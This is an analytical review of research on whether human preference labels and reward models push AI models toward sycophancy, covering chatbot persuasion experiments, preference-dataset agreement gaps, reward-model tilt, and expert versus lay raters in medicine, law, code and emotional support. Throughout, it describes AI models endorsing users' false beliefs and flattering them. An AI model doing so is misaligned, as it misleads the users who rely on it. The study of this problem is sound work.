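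The closest experiments are probably those in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked students 30 questions, mainly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. The students could not look anything up and were right about half the time. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that had been told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

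On the last question, the chatbot always argued against the student's answer. In the first experiment, the last question was one the student felt unsure about, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of students switched to the chatbot's answer if it had been right in the first four, and 61% still switched if it had been wrong in all four. False answers persuaded 82% of students and true ones 76%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

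Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed feedback to learn to distrust an unhelpful chatbot. With feedback, they followed a consistently helpful chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time.

But this feedback is different from being able to check an answer before labelling it. Students received it after their final decision, so it could only help them judge how far to trust the chatbot next time. A rater comparing two anonymous answers could not use that information. The conversations also varied between students, so those with and without feedback did not see the same arguments.

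The students' behaviour suggests a limit to belief-matching. When they were unsure, most of them gave up their own answer after a conversation that lasted just over a minute on average. Each extra ten points of confidence on a 100-point scale lowered the odds of persuasion by about 11%. Across the experiments, true arguments were more persuasive than false ones only among people who were already very confident. A developer who measures prior accuracy, q, should therefore also measure how firmly raters hold their beliefs, because one well-written paragraph may persuade a rater to abandon a true belief.

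The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could record what raters believe about a set of misconceptions, wait a week, and then show them all the same pairs of answers, giving half the raters a browser and enough time to use it. The table shows the predictions of two simplified versions of the rival views. Both assume that raters settle 10% of pairs without a browser and 60% with one. In the first, raters who haven't settled a pair follow their own belief 90% of the time. In the second, they choose the persuasive wrong answer 60% of the time, whatever they believed.

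| Rater | Correct labels if belief decides | Correct labels if persuasion decides |
|---|---|---|
| True belief, no browser | 91% | 46% |
| False belief, no browser | 19% | 46% |
| True belief, browser | 96% | 76% |
| False belief, browser | 64% | 76% |

Well-informed raters without a browser outperform misinformed raters with one by 27 points if belief alone determines raters' choices, but underperform them by 30 points if persuasion alone does. Real raters would probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

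Raters who hold true beliefs may also search better or read more carefully. Researchers could separate knowledge from these traits by teaching the relevant facts to randomly chosen raters beforehand. They could also measure agreement bias by showing some raters the same two answers under a neutral question, so that neither answer agrees with anything the user said. The misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues collected would be a good starting point, once researchers removed the claims that might be true.

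## What preference datasets and reward models reward, by kind of claim

Existing preference datasets contain tens of thousands of choices between answers that differ in how much they agree with the user, and researchers can sort those choices by the kind of claim the user made. These datasets cannot replace the missing experiment, because nobody recorded what the raters believed or looked up.

### 15,000 pairs and 23 features

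In 2023, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which weighted these features to estimate the probability that raters preferred one answer over the other. On pairs not used in the fitting, it predicted the raters' choice 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time.

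With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. An answer with five such advantages would be preferred 77% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though it did not rank first in every version of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

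An answer that endorses a user's false belief therefore gains from matching the belief and loses from being untruthful. The regression can't show whether raters treat false beliefs differently from true ones, because it uses a single weight for belief-matching for all claims. If most users in the dataset were right, much of that weight could come from raters rewarding correct answers.

### Grading the claim before the answer

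Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the user's claim before judging the response. Their language-model grader uses the validity labels described earlier. "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid, "turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, "remote work is more productive" is contested, and "my boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable. The grader then scores the assistant's response from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit validation. It flags both inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback, where the assistant strongly challenges a valid claim.

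Three of the researchers judged 299 responses to test the grader. Its flags for inappropriate agreement matched their majority view 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a response that most of the researchers thought acceptable, so it probably overcounts inappropriate agreement.

The researchers kept only conversations in which the user made a claim. The table repeats the earlier gaps, which are how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, and adds the result of leaving out ties.

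| Dataset | Pairs | Equally agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable answer wins, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18,060 | 39.6% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 51.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 69.8% | +1.5 | 52% |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, Anthropic's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's voters favoured it equally often. The gap is larger in Anthropic's dataset only because fewer of its pairs are ties. Grades from two other models also gave positive gaps in all three datasets, although one model's grades gave Chatbot Arena a larger gap than Anthropic's dataset and the other's gave them equal gaps. Any two graders' verdicts on which answer was more agreeable, if either, matched in only 54% to 61% of pairs, so small differences between the datasets mean little.

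### Wrongly agreeing and wrongly disagreeing

The figures for inappropriate agreement and pushback help distinguish a preference for agreement from a preference for accuracy. The next table covers only pairs in which exactly one answer had the fault.

| Dataset | Answer that wrongly agrees wins | Answer that wrongly pushes back loses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 74% |
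| Community Alignment | 50% | 61% |

Raters who cared only about agreement would favour the agreeable answer equally whether the user was right or wrong, so both columns would show the same figure. The two figures are close for Anthropic's crowdworkers, but Chatbot Arena's voters punished unjustified contradiction much more than they rewarded unjustified agreement.

If agreement and accuracy each add a fixed amount to the log-odds that an answer wins, they work together when the user is right and against each other when the user is wrong. By this rough calculation, agreement adds 0.63 in Chatbot Arena and accuracy adds 0.42. In Anthropic's dataset, agreement adds 0.34 and accuracy only 0.02, which fits Bai and colleagues' admission that they had not expected much fact-checking from their crowdworkers. In Community Alignment, agreement adds 0.23 and accuracy 0.21.

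These estimates depend on the grader's labels, and the grader tends to flag acceptable agreement, which would make accuracy look less important than it is. A strong challenge to a true claim may also sound rude, giving raters another reason to reject it.

### True, contested, invalid and unverifiable claims

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also calculated the gap for different kinds of claim, in percentage points:

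| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
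| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because raters favoured agreement when the user was factually correct. The researchers conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people generally like flattery and teach it to models.

Invalid moral claims, which are one-sided or mistaken judgements about other people, are the clearest exception, but only in Chatbot Arena. In one of the researchers' examples of a moral or interpersonal conversation, a tenant plans to punish a negligent landlord by posting bad reviews from several accounts. An answer can sympathise with the tenant about the mould in his home without endorsing fake reviews.

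The paper reports a gap for any group with more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, sampling error would be around 14 points either way, so the gaps of +3.4 and −2.3 may not differ from zero. The +23.4 gap would be hard to attribute to chance even in a group that small.

The gap also varied with whether users seemed to want criticism. In Chatbot Arena, the gap on valid claims was 21.8 points when users had signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement and 13.4 when they had invited criticism. When users had invited criticism of an invalid claim, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often (a gap of −3.5), while the gap was +6.7 in Anthropic's dataset and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so people who asked for criticism seem to have been willing to reward it.

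False factual claims would best test whether raters can tell truth from error. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 10.1 points for invalid factual claims and 3.4 for valid ones. Most of that difference comes from ties, which made up 52% of pairs for invalid claims and 80% for valid ones. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 60% of the time when the claim was invalid and 59% when it was valid, so these annotators' choices barely distinguished false claims from true ones. However, the result for invalid claims rests on only 375 pairs, drawn from about 125 choices among four answers.

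### Is agreement favoured where checking is hard?

If raters fall back on agreement when they can't check a claim, the gap should be larger for claims that are harder to settle. One comparison fits this prediction in all three datasets. The gap was larger for contested moral claims than for contested factual ones, by 4.9 points in Anthropic's dataset, 11.8 in Chatbot Arena and 2.2 in Community Alignment. A rater can look for evidence on whether remote work is more productive, but can't settle who was in the wrong in a family quarrel by searching. People may also hold moral views more firmly than factual ones, or find it ruder to contradict them, and either would produce the same difference.

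Unverifiable claims fit the pattern less well. Only the user can check them, yet their gaps were smaller than those for valid claims about the user's own actions. The results for stakes were also mixed. The gap fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes in Anthropic's dataset, but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena. One might expect a fall in both, because people should check more, and so favor agreement less, when an error could do harm.

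None of these comparisons measures how hard a claim is for a rater to check. The validity labels describe the evidence for a claim, but a rater might refute one invalid claim in seconds and need legal training to refute another. The researchers also did not measure the raters' expertise, beliefs or fact-checking.

The datasets differ in procedure as well as in raters. For example, Chatbot Arena's voters usually compared answers from two different models, while Community Alignment's annotators chose among four answers. Community Alignment's small gaps could therefore reflect differences in the instructions or the answers offered rather than better judgement. The pattern for contested claims weakly supports the view that checking matters most, and the other results do not clearly favour either view.

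### Comfort and framing in personal advice

Requests for personal advice are an extreme case, because they often have no answer a rater could look up. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) studies how language models protect a user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A response can do this by reassuring the user, hedging its suggestions, recommending ways to cope with the situation rather than change it, or accepting the assumptions behind the question. For example, one user wanted to become more fearless after bad falls and nearly being hit by a car while longboarding. A list of tips would accept the assumption that the user should be less afraid, which a response could instead challenge by saying that some fear is sensible.

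In 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets, the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest only ways of coping. *ELEPHANT*, a 2026 version of the same work, covers four datasets and also concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences it found as significant but small.

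Accepting the user's framing is the behaviour closest to endorsing a false belief, and the 2025 analysis found no sign that preference labels rewarded it. Yet the eight language models that Cheng and colleagues tested accepted the framing in 90% of responses, compared with 60% for people answering the same questions. Preference labels may not be the main source of this behaviour. Alternatively, nearly all the answers shown to raters may have accepted the framing, leaving few pairs in which raters could reward a challenge.

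### How labels become scores

The average log-odds introduced at the start, which Shapira and colleagues call the mixed-pair bias statistic, connects the labels to the reward. If P is the share of raters who prefer a particular endorsing answer to a particular correcting one, the statistic for a false-belief prompt is

B = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs

If raters follow the usual formula for fitting a reward model, B equals the endorsing answers' average score minus the correcting answers' average score.

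Real raters may not follow the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the difference in average scores can then fall short of B by at most ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and all the actual and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the shares lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the shortfall is at most 0.22, so endorsement scores higher on average whenever B is above 0.22.

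The statistic can be used to calculate how many experts a pool of raters needs. Suppose 60% of lay raters and 10% of experts prefer the endorsing answer. If experts make up a fraction e of the pool, then a fraction 0.6 − 0.5e of the labels favour the endorsing answer. The last column of the table applies the idealised training described earlier, with β = 5, to an assistant that initially gives the two answers equally often.

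| Experts in the pool | Endorsing answer wins | Its score advantage | Assistant endorses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | +0.41 | 88% |
| 10% | 55% | +0.20 | 73% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 27% |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 | 4% |

The labels favour correction once experts make up more than a fifth of the pool. By the threshold worked out earlier, lay raters could produce the same result without experts if they settled about 17% of pairs by checking. In general, if a share a of lay raters and a share b of experts prefer the endorsing answer, experts must make up more than (a − 0.5) / (a − b) of the pool for the labels to favour correction. That requirement rises to 38% if 75% of lay raters prefer the endorsing answer, and to 50% if 40% of experts prefer it and the lay share stays at its original value.

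The experts must also know the subject of the prompt. If a fifth of raters are experts but are spread evenly over ten fields, only 2% will be experts on the subject of any one prompt, and the endorsing answer will win 59% of the labels. A developer could avoid this by sending each prompt to experts in its field.

### When a favourable average isn't enough

The example treats every endorsing answer alike. Suppose a pool that is 10% expert chooses a persuasive endorsing answer over a correction 55% of the time, but a clumsy one 5% of the time. If nine in ten of the assistant's endorsing answers are persuasive, B is −0.11, so the average favours correction, but the persuasive answers still score higher than the correction. In the idealised training, an assistant that starts out endorsing the user half the time ends up doing so slightly less often when β is 0.1, but 71% of the time when β is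 5, because stronger optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers more heavily. A developer therefore needs to know how raters respond to the most persuasive errors.

A reward model may also fail to recognise which claims are false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that labels in a dataset full of valid claims could favour agreement for good reasons and still teach a general link between agreement and reward. For example, suppose 80% of pairs concern true claims and 20% concern false ones, and raters prefer agreement on 80% of the true-claim pairs and 30% of the false-claim pairs. Agreement then wins 70% of all labels, and a reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones will score agreement 0.85 higher whether the claim is true or false.

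More accurate raters would make this problem worse. If they preferred agreement 95% of the time for true claims and 5% for false ones, agreement would win 77% of labels, and its advantage would grow to 1.21. A real reward model will distinguish some false claims from true ones, so the effect should be smaller, but expert labels can't correct its scores for the claims it can't distinguish. Adding more false-belief prompts to the data, as the researchers' advice to balance datasets implies, would help.

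### Testing reward models directly

Shapira and colleagues measured how often three public reward models trained on human comparisons favour agreement with the user. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question and suggested a wrong answer, such as asking whether muscle can turn into fat and adding "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged an answer the assistant had already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. The researchers then scored these answers with the reward models.

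On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that supported the user got a higher average score, which the researchers call a reward tilt. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. All three are small compared with those leading developers can use. The instructions may also have made the supportive answers warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so some of the tilt may be a preference for style.

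The next test used a different language model to check whether tilt predicts behaviour. That model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts tilted towards agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

This could help to explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against the Claude 2 reward model. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, repeating such mistakes became more common, as did tailoring feedback to whether the user liked a piece of writing. The researchers also made a version of the reward model that favoured truthful answers more, by adding a request for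 them to the start of each conversation. The answers it selected were less sycophantic, so the original seems to have detected some errors without penalising them enough.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of an assistant's sycophancy comes from preference training by testing three openly documented models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Three tests covered whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's face. Before preference training, when the models had learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Including the decreases, the average change across all nine was only about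 0.3 points.

This weakens the case that raters cause most sycophancy, at least in these models. It is weaker evidence about human labels in general, because an AI judge supplied preference labels for Tülu 3. Larger changes in opposite directions on different prompts could also average out to a small change, as Shapira and colleagues found when they sorted prompts by tilt.

### If the tilted prompts are the hard ones

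Shapira and colleagues did not record how easily raters could have checked each prompt. If the tilted prompts are mostly the ones raters find hard to check, preference training would correct users' obvious mistakes and reinforce their subtle ones. This is an inference, and the evidence for it is incomplete. Sharma and colleagues' reward model favoured the false answer most often on the hardest misconceptions, although they measured difficulty by Claude 2's uncertainty. But tilt was about as common on trivia questions, many of which anyone can look up, as on questions about popular misconceptions.

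If the inference is right, an average score could hide the damage. Suppose an assistant endorses 30% of users' false beliefs before training, on easy-to-check and hard-to-check prompts alike. After training, it endorses 10% on the 65% of prompts that are easy to check and 60% on the 35% that are hard to check. Its overall rate falls to 27.5%, which looks like a modest improvement, even though the rate has doubled on the prompts where users are least able to notice the error.

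A developer could act on this bias without knowing its cause. Before any further training, they could take prompts with a known correct answer and have the reward model score answers that endorse the error and answers that correct it. They could then reserve expert raters, or extra checking time, for the roughly one-third of prompts where the endorsing answers score higher.

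## Expert and lay raters compared in medicine, law, code and emotional support

Preference datasets rarely record how much their raters know about the subject. Studies in which experts and lay people rate the same answers show more clearly what expertise adds. Many of these studies are in medicine, and hardly any were designed to measure agreement bias.

### Accuracy, preference and agreement bias

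Accuracy is how often a rater's verdict on an answer is right. Preference for correct answers is how often the rater picks the correct answer from a pair. Measuring agreement bias requires two versions of the same comparison, one that states the user's belief and one that doesn't.

A group can do well on the first two measures and badly on the third, as in this invented example:

| Raters | Pick the wrong answer when the question is neutral | Pick the wrong answer when the user has stated it | Agreement bias |
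|---|---|---|---|
| Lay | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Expert | 5% | 20% | 15 points |

The experts choose better than the lay raters on both kinds of question, yet the user's opinion sways them three times as much.

Good results on false-belief prompts limit how large agreement bias can be, because the bias is the difference between two shares and can't exceed the larger one. If experts pick the endorsing answer in only 3% of answer pairs for these prompts, their agreement bias is at most 3 points. Good results on neutral questions put no useful limit on the bias. Most of the medical studies used ordinary questions from patients or doctors and did not separate out those that contained a false belief, so their results can't be used to set such a limit.

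### Lay readers and doubtful medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay people notice when a medical answer is poor. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these votes, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

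Next, 96 lay people each read and rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The task did not include a search step.

| Answer | Lay people called it valid | Trust, out of 5 | Willingness to follow it, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Lay people accepted the doubtful answers almost as often as the good ones, and slightly more often than the doctors' answers. The differences in their willingness to follow the advice were small and could be due to chance.

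The 87% is not an error rate, because an answer counted as low in accuracy even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". Some of these answers may have been debatable rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of the four also rated the doctors' answers, and they scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference. Distrust of AI may therefore have led the original physicians to rate some answers low.

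GPT-3 is long out of date, so the 44% figure isn't evidence about current models. The result about readers could still hold, because newer models' mistakes are probably at least as well written.

In *But it sounded confident*, lay participants mostly agreed with accurate medical advice from a chatbot. They were strongly sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios but showed a good deal of agreement with it in others.

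In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. When the messages asked for general education, the patients trusted physicians' and chatbot replies about equally. When the messages concerned medical decisions, they gave the chatbot's replies one of the two lowest trust ratings 49% of the time, compared with 7% for physicians' replies. They also found the chatbot's replies about decisions less complete. Patients can notice that a reply skips part of the question without knowing whether the rest is correct, which may be why they can judge some kinds of answers much better than others.

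In a smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same answers. The lay people rated every model favourably, with little difference between models. Their trust in Gemini's answers rose with the physicians' accuracy scores, but they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored them as more accurate. Neither pattern is secure with so few raters, but the second suggests how a lay label could count against a correct answer even when the rater's beliefs play no part.

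### Doctors and patients choosing from the same pairs

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, used a method closer to how developers collect preference labels. Three doctors and three patients compared 263 pairs of answers to questions about inflammatory bowel disease. One answer in each pair came from a book written mainly by specialists and the other from GPT-3.5.

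Overall, the six raters chose ChatGPT's answer over the book's 48.4% of the time. Doctors and patients both rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete, but the doctors rated the book as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT as more accurate.

The patients may have mistaken completeness for accuracy, since the two scores were correlated across all the ratings (0.76), but nobody independently established which answers were correct. The study required the patients, but not the doctors, to be people who had not read the book. The doctors were also among the study's authors and may have recognised the specialists' answers.

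Doctors can also agree about which answer is better while differing in what they see wrong with the worse one. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, collected 70 questions about medicines, nearly all of them from physicians, that had reached a hospital's drug information centre. Three doctors compared the centre's answers with GPT-3.5's, without knowing which was which. All three preferred the centre's answers, and at nearly the same rate. The share of ChatGPT answers in which they reported a factual error varied much more:

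| Evaluator | Experience | ChatGPT answers with a reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor in internal medicine and toxicology | 1 year | 45.7% |
| Junior doctor in internal medicine | 4 years | 32.9% |
| Specialist in clinical pharmacology | 23 years | 55.7% |

The specialist reported errors in 16 more of the 70 answers than the doctor with four years' experience, although the three evaluators would look interchangeable from their preference labels alone. Some of the reported errors may not have been errors, and with one person at each level, the differences may reflect the individuals rather than their expertise. Still, the evaluators' order by reported errors doesn't follow their years of practice, and the two who reported more errors both had some training in how drugs or poisons act on the body.

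Experts sometimes prefer a chatbot's answers to those of other experts. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, specialists rated ChatGPT's answers above those of an expert panel for both correctness and empathy. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a large lay sample compared chatbot and physician replies from an online forum. Like expert raters in an earlier study, they found the chatbot's replies better and more empathic.

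Lay raters who prefer AI answers are not necessarily mistaken. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI replies. Clinicians who checked the replies generally found occasional inaccuracies but no major harmful errors.

### Clinicians' votes and their own ratings

In most comparisons, one group supplies the preferences and another supplies the facts. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, had the same clinicians supply both. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries chose between answers from unnamed models and also scored each answer's accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to +2. For 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the scores of the chosen and rejected answers compared as follows:

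| The chosen answer's score was | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| The same | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Lower | 2.1% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety, because so many of the chosen answers were no safer than the rejected ones. The same figures also support a more favorable view of those preferences. When clinicians saw a difference in accuracy, they chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time, and when they saw a difference in harmlessness, they chose the less harmful one 93% of the time.

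In more than a third of the comparisons, the two answers tied on accuracy, so something else decided the clinician's vote, and a reward model fitted to these votes will learn whatever that was. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.59 versus 0.55, where 0 means no better than guessing). All the features together reached only 0.73, so the two groups of features overlap heavily. Completeness is also more than a surface cue in medicine, because a reader needs medical knowledge to notice a missing warning.

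The 97% measures consistency between two judgements by the same person, so it doesn't show that the clinicians were right. A clinician may have scored an answer as more accurate because she liked it. A clinician who shared a patient's false belief would score an answer endorsing it as accurate, vote for it, and appear consistent. Researchers could rule this out by having a second clinician score the answers without seeing the vote, or by using questions with settled answers.

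The model ranked first by votes received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the model ranked second. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the clinicians did not test every model on the same cases, but they do show that a ranking by votes can't replace a count of harmful answers.

### How far experts agree

If there is a right verdict on an answer and experts disagree about it, at least one of them must be wrong, so the rate of disagreement limits how accurate they can be on average. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses the largest set of expert judgements covered here, taken from a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025. In this set, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether a model's response met a stated criterion, covering matters such as emergency referrals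 and asking for missing context.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and nearly every case had exactly two graders. When two graders disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so the physicians' average error rate was at least half of 22.5%, and their average accuracy was at most about 89%. It may have been lower, since two physicians can agree and both be wrong.

Much of the 77.5% agreement could also arise by chance. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two raters who did so at random at that rate would agree on 65% of cases.

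Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of clear cases and 13.4% of cases in which the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain. Physicians can know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed and recognise a response that conveys this. But if a patient hasn't mentioned her age or her other medicines, they have to guess, and they may guess differently. More context in the prompt should therefore make answers easier to verify, even for experts, although missing context and ambiguous wording account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

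In other studies, too, experts agreed more on some judgements than on others. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), licensed clinicians' scores fell within one point of each other between 63% and 93% of the time, depending on what they were scoring. Clinicians in *The Persona Paradox* (2026) agreed moderately about which responses were safer, with a kappa of 0.43 when they were reasonably confident. A kappa of 0 means raters agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 means they always agree. The clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements about the quality of a model's reasoning. A developer who asked them only to pick a winner would not have known they were unsure.

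Some disagreement between raters is unrelated to what they know. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students in computer science label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. Two students judged each pair, choosing one answer or neither, and they agreed 59% of the time. At a different time, the students also scored the same answers individually. A student's scores matched their choice between the two answers only 60% of the time, so the students were about as inconsistent with themselves as with one another.

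Inconsistency of this kind pulls every group's results towards an even split, which shrinks both the measured difference between experts and lay people and the measured agreement bias. If a tenth of labels were chosen by coin toss, a true bias of 15 points would show up as 13.5.

### Law, code and long answers

Legal advice is hard for lay people to check. They can find the text of a law online, but they can't easily tell whether an exception applies to them or how courts have interpreted the law. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 288 lay participants, using advice written by lawyers and by a language model. Participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. Participants could still tell the model's text from the lawyers' more often than chance, whereas Shekar and colleagues'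 participants correctly guessed the source of medical answers only about half the time.

Willingness to act on advice is a preference and doesn't show whether the advice was correct. Lawyers would have to grade the same texts to establish whether lay people preferred the worse ones. A study of agreement bias would also need to vary whether the person asking states an opinion. For example, a tenant could ask about her deposit in one version and add in another that she is sure the landlord has broken the law.

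Programmers can check code by running it, while lawyers have no equivalent test. Running the code helps lay people less, because they can see whether a web page opens but not whether it stores passwords safely. Programmers also miss faults. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, they approved nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs even though they could test them.

Some developers now match raters to subjects. HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection of more than 40,000 labels that Nvidia released in 2025, used specialist annotators for science, coding and languages other than English. Using specialists should raise both prior accuracy and the checking probability, but the dataset doesn't show by how much because lay raters didn't label the same pairs.

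In an earlier study, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to choose between long answers and explain each choice in writing. The written reasons show whether an expert rejected an answer for a factual error or for its tone. They may not reveal agreement bias, though, since a rater who favours an answer because it fits her own belief will probably write that it is more accurate.

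Code would also suit a direct test of agreement bias, because a full set of hidden tests can determine which answer is correct. Researchers could show programmers and non-programmers the same two repairs to a faulty program, one that works and one that changes the wrong line. Half the raters would see a plain request for help, and the other half would see a request in which the user blames that same wrong line.

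### Emotional support has no answer key

Suppose a woman writes that her sister skipped her birthday dinner to punish her. A reply can say that the evening sounds painful, or go further and call the sister cruel, though no rater can look up why the sister stayed away.

This makes emotional support an unusual test of expertise. In medicine, an expert may do better because she already knows the fact or can find it quickly. An expert in emotional support has neither advantage, so any effect of training must come from what she notices in a reply and what she counts as good support. But researchers can't score anyone's accuracy. They can only measure how consistently experts apply a set of definitions and how closely other people match the experts.

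Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts and a larger group of crowdworkers annotate 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Both groups answered 21 questions from four frameworks, including how far the supporter had validated the other person's emotions. The median kappa for agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

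Experts and crowdworkers sometimes read the same words in opposite ways. In one of the four sets of conversations, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations where experts judged the supporter dismissive. No two experts split this way. In one example, the supporter said that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. Four crowdworkers read the remark in four different ways, and only one thought it dismissed the person's feelings.

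Crowdworkers could produce the 48% figure even if each was wrong far less than half the time. A typical conversation in this set had three crowdworkers, and if each independently had a 20% chance of misreading it, at least one would do so in 49% of conversations. The comparison also slightly favours the experts, because the researchers selected these conversations using the experts' own median rating.

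Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay people give supporters credit for good intentions, while experts judge the effect of what supporters say. Crowdworkers with an hour's training still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, and so did the crowd's average rating.

It is less clear that developers should prefer the experts' judgement. For six of the questions, the people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel. The crowdworkers' ratings matched theirs better (median kappa 0.33) than the experts' did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers and the people who had asked for support may have agreed only because both rated generously. But if the aim is for the user to feel understood, experts applying a framework cannot overrule the user's own report. Experts may also agree with one another because they learned the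 same habits in training.

None of this measures agreement bias, because most of the 21 questions concern feelings, and a supporter can validate a feeling without accepting the person's explanation for it.

### Noticing agreement and rewarding it

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model replied to each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers distinguished between soothing the user's feelings, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of what had happened or who was to blame.

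Two raters from a professional counselling programme marked these behaviours in 60 replies, without knowing which role had produced each one. A group of 94 American adults judged the same replies and 30 others, with about three people rating each reply. Chi and colleagues then compared the lay majority with the experts wherever both experts agreed:

| Behaviour | Lay majority saw it when both experts did | Lay majority called it absent when both experts did |
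|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

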